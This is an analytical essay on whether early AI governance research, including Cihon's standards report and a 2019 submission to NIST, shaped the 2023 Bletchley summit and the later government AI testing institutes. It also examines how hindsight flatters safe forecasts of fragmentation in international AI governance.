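Cihon tried to influence the American government within two months of publishing his report. The Center for the Governance of AI and three other groups submitted *Developing a Federal AI Standards Engagement Plan* (2019) to NIST, which had asked for comments on its plans for AI standards. The submission lists Cihon as the first contact and cites his report.

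It repeated his argument that markets neglect safety research and proposed a process standard much like his prototype. It also recommended that the government announce that future contracts would require compliance with AI standards, and consider using the WTO's dispute system against countries that ignored international standards.

The submission's most interesting proposal was a National Testbed for AI within NIST, which would bring together experts from across the agency and give outside researchers data and computing power for work on measurement and standards. Four years later, the United States put its AI safety institute in NIST, but the submission doesn't show that Cihon and his colleagues persuaded anyone. NIST was an obvious place for the institute, since measurement is the agency's job and it already tested biometric systems.

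Cihon later joined the agency. According to TechCongress' *Peter Cihon*, he is a senior adviser at CAISI, where he leads partnerships with industry and the development of standards. He previously ran AI and cybersecurity policy at GitHub, a platform where programmers share code, and advised the OECD's AI observatory and the UN's advisory body on AI.

The appointment is better evidence of influence than a citation, because someone in that job can shape American policy on standards. It doesn't show that the 2019 report led to the institute's creation. The profile uses the name CAISI, which dates from June 2025, long after the Bletchley summit. Governments also hire specialists in subjects that already interest them, so the appointment may be a result of the new interest in AI rather than a cause of it.

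Cihon's research has also changed subject. AI-FAR's page on him describes a project on how existing law could keep people in control of AI agents, and mentions international institutions among the subjects of his earlier work. Maas stayed closer to the original question in his book and his later papers on international institutions.

Some colleagues of Cihon, Maas and Kemp had more direct access to governments. Jade Leung, who commented on Cihon's report and signed the 2019 submission that asked for a UN regime on AI, later became chief technology officer of the British AI institute. In 2025, the ITU thanked Robert Trager for advice on its AI governance meetings. Trager leads work on international governance at Cihon's former centre, but did not write either of the early texts. People from this small field reached influential positions, but that does not show that governments adopted the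 particular designs the three had discussed.

### Why governments acted in 2023

The early analyses were not enough on their own to move governments before 2023. Cihon's report had been public for four years when Britain announced its summit, and it cited a survey in which AI researchers expected machines to match people at many tasks within a decade. Governments acted after politicians and voters could try such a system for themselves.

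OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Rishi Sunak announced the summit about six months later. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination dates the surge of interest to late 2022 and attributes it to generative AI and to world leaders' warnings about existential risk. Vermeer writes that ChatGPT and similar systems sharply increased policymakers' interest. The UN Secretary-General had publicly expressed concern about generative AI by June 2023, according to United Nations University's *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*.

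The release of ChatGPT explains the timing well, but not everything that followed. The plan for the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence dated from 2020, but the body began work only in October 2023, and generative AI seems to have revived the plan. A 2019 submission to a UN panel by Kemp, Cihon, Maas and their colleagues may have contributed a little, but officials could easily have thought of an advisory body without it.

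British politics, rather than a popular chatbot, partly explains why Britain held a summit and set up a testing institute. Hosting the summit gave Sunak a prominent role in a subject on which the largest powers had not yet settled their positions. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* reports that Sunak also proposed an international research centre modelled on CERN, which has 23 member states and costs more than a billion Swiss francs a year. Such a centre would have taken far longer to arrange than a national institute, which needed only one government's money. The institute survived Sunak's departure from office in 2024, which suggests that it met a need beyond his political interests.

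Companies also had influence. Britain could not test a model before release unless its developer agreed, so the leading laboratories could in effect veto that part of the plan. Roberts and colleagues also argued that large companies had steered the summit towards speculative dangers. Yet OpenAI's Sam Altman had publicly called for an international agency like the one for nuclear energy, which would have been much stronger than anything agreed at Bletchley. Lobbying therefore explains why testing was voluntary better than it explains the summit as a whole. Altman's call is limited evidence, however, because a company risks little by supporting an agency that governments are unlikely to create.

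Much of the format of the AI summits came from older diplomacy. In November 2011, Britain hosted a conference on cyberspace in London, the first in an informal series that continued in Budapest, Seoul, The Hague and New Delhi. The AI summits followed a similar pattern, with meetings in Seoul and New Delhi. The scientific report commissioned at Bletchley resembles the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which Canada and France had already tried to copy for AI in 2018. British officials could have thought of both the summits and the report without reading a paper on regime complexes.

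This also makes it harder to use the reappearance of ideas as evidence of influence. Cihon and colleagues thought small, informal groups might act faster than a central body, and the first summits seemed to confirm this, but they had taken the point from a 2019 study of the G7 by Jean-Frédéric Morin and others. The risk tiers in companies' safety frameworks look like those in Cihon's prototype, but he had borrowed the idea from functional safety standards. Two documents that draw on the same older source will look alike even if neither influenced the other.

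On this evidence, ChatGPT best explains why governments acted when they did. British ambitions, the companies' cooperation and familiar diplomatic formats explain more of what they did. The early researchers probably helped make advanced AI a respectable policy subject and train people who could work on it. There is little evidence that either of the two main texts changed a decision about the Bletchley summit.

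### How hindsight flatters the early texts

The 2020 forecast that fragmentation would probably persist has come true, but it was a very safe one. Most new international issues begin with several organisations claiming responsibility for part of them, and building a central institution takes years. Cihon and colleagues wrote that without a global government, "some fragmentation will always prevail". They set no date for judging the forecast and did not say how much centralisation would have proved it wrong.

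A correct forecast of fragmentation is only weak evidence of insight, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that governance of nine out of ten new issues remains fragmented for the first several years. Someone who knows nothing about AI should then put the chance of fragmentation at 90 percent, while an expert with real insight might say 95 percent. If we initially think a forecaster is equally likely to have insight or to be relying on the general pattern, a correct forecast raises the chance of insight from 50 percent to only about 51 percent.

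A riskier forecast would be much stronger evidence of insight. Suppose an insightful expert in 2020 had given a 30 percent chance that several governments would soon test companies' models before release, when the general pattern suggested only 5 percent. The same calculation would now put the chance of insight at about 86 percent, even though the expert had thought the event unlikely.

The other main conclusion, that the results of centralisation depend on the design of the central body, is even harder to test, because the body's design could explain either success or failure. This makes it a weak prediction, though it is reasonable advice for someone designing an institution.

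The proposals made between 2017 and 2020 were also so varied that at least one was likely to look sensible by 2026. Considering only the texts that have aged well makes the field seem more far-sighted than it was.

Two of Cihon's claims deserve more credit than the forecast of fragmentation because they could more easily have proved wrong. He wrote that companies would not adopt standards for fundamental research without a concerted effort, and that the politics of AI standards might become more contentious.

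### What the texts did not foresee

Neither of the main texts predicted that governments would set up institutes to test companies' most capable models before release. Cihon came close. He imagined independent certification, monitoring of large computing projects and a common way to assess how dangerous a system was. He also cited OpenAI's 2019 decision to limit the release of GPT-2, an early language model, as an example of the risks of open publication. But he expected third parties to issue the certificates and standards bodies to provide the measurements, and he did not suggest that a government should examine such a model before release.

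The 2020 analysis is further from what governments later did. It suggested that a central body could have its own forecasting staff, and that researchers and leading AI companies could share technical expertise and warn of new problems. It did not consider what would happen if individual governments built up that expertise themselves. It compared international organisations, so it had less reason to cover new national ones.

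The National Testbed in the submission to NIST is the nearest match to the later institutes, since it would have been a government facility for measuring AI. But it would have helped researchers develop tests and standards, while the institutes also tested particular models for dangerous abilities.

The early analyses also contained little about general-purpose models as products. The 2020 analysis listed subjects such as self-driving vehicles, surveillance, medicine, cybercrime and autonomous weapons, along with the much more distant possibility of machines that could do every job. It omitted something in between, a single model that millions of people could use for ordinary work and that might also help someone attack a computer network. Such a model is hard to assign to separate bodies for health, transport and defence, which strengthens the argument for governing it at the source.

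The early analyses recognised that computing power and expertise were concentrated in a few places, and that powerful states could choose the forums that suited them. But they expected states to use this power mainly in disputes over rules and organisations. They did not anticipate that the American government would ask its companies to withhold new models from a close ally's testers, as it did in September 2026.
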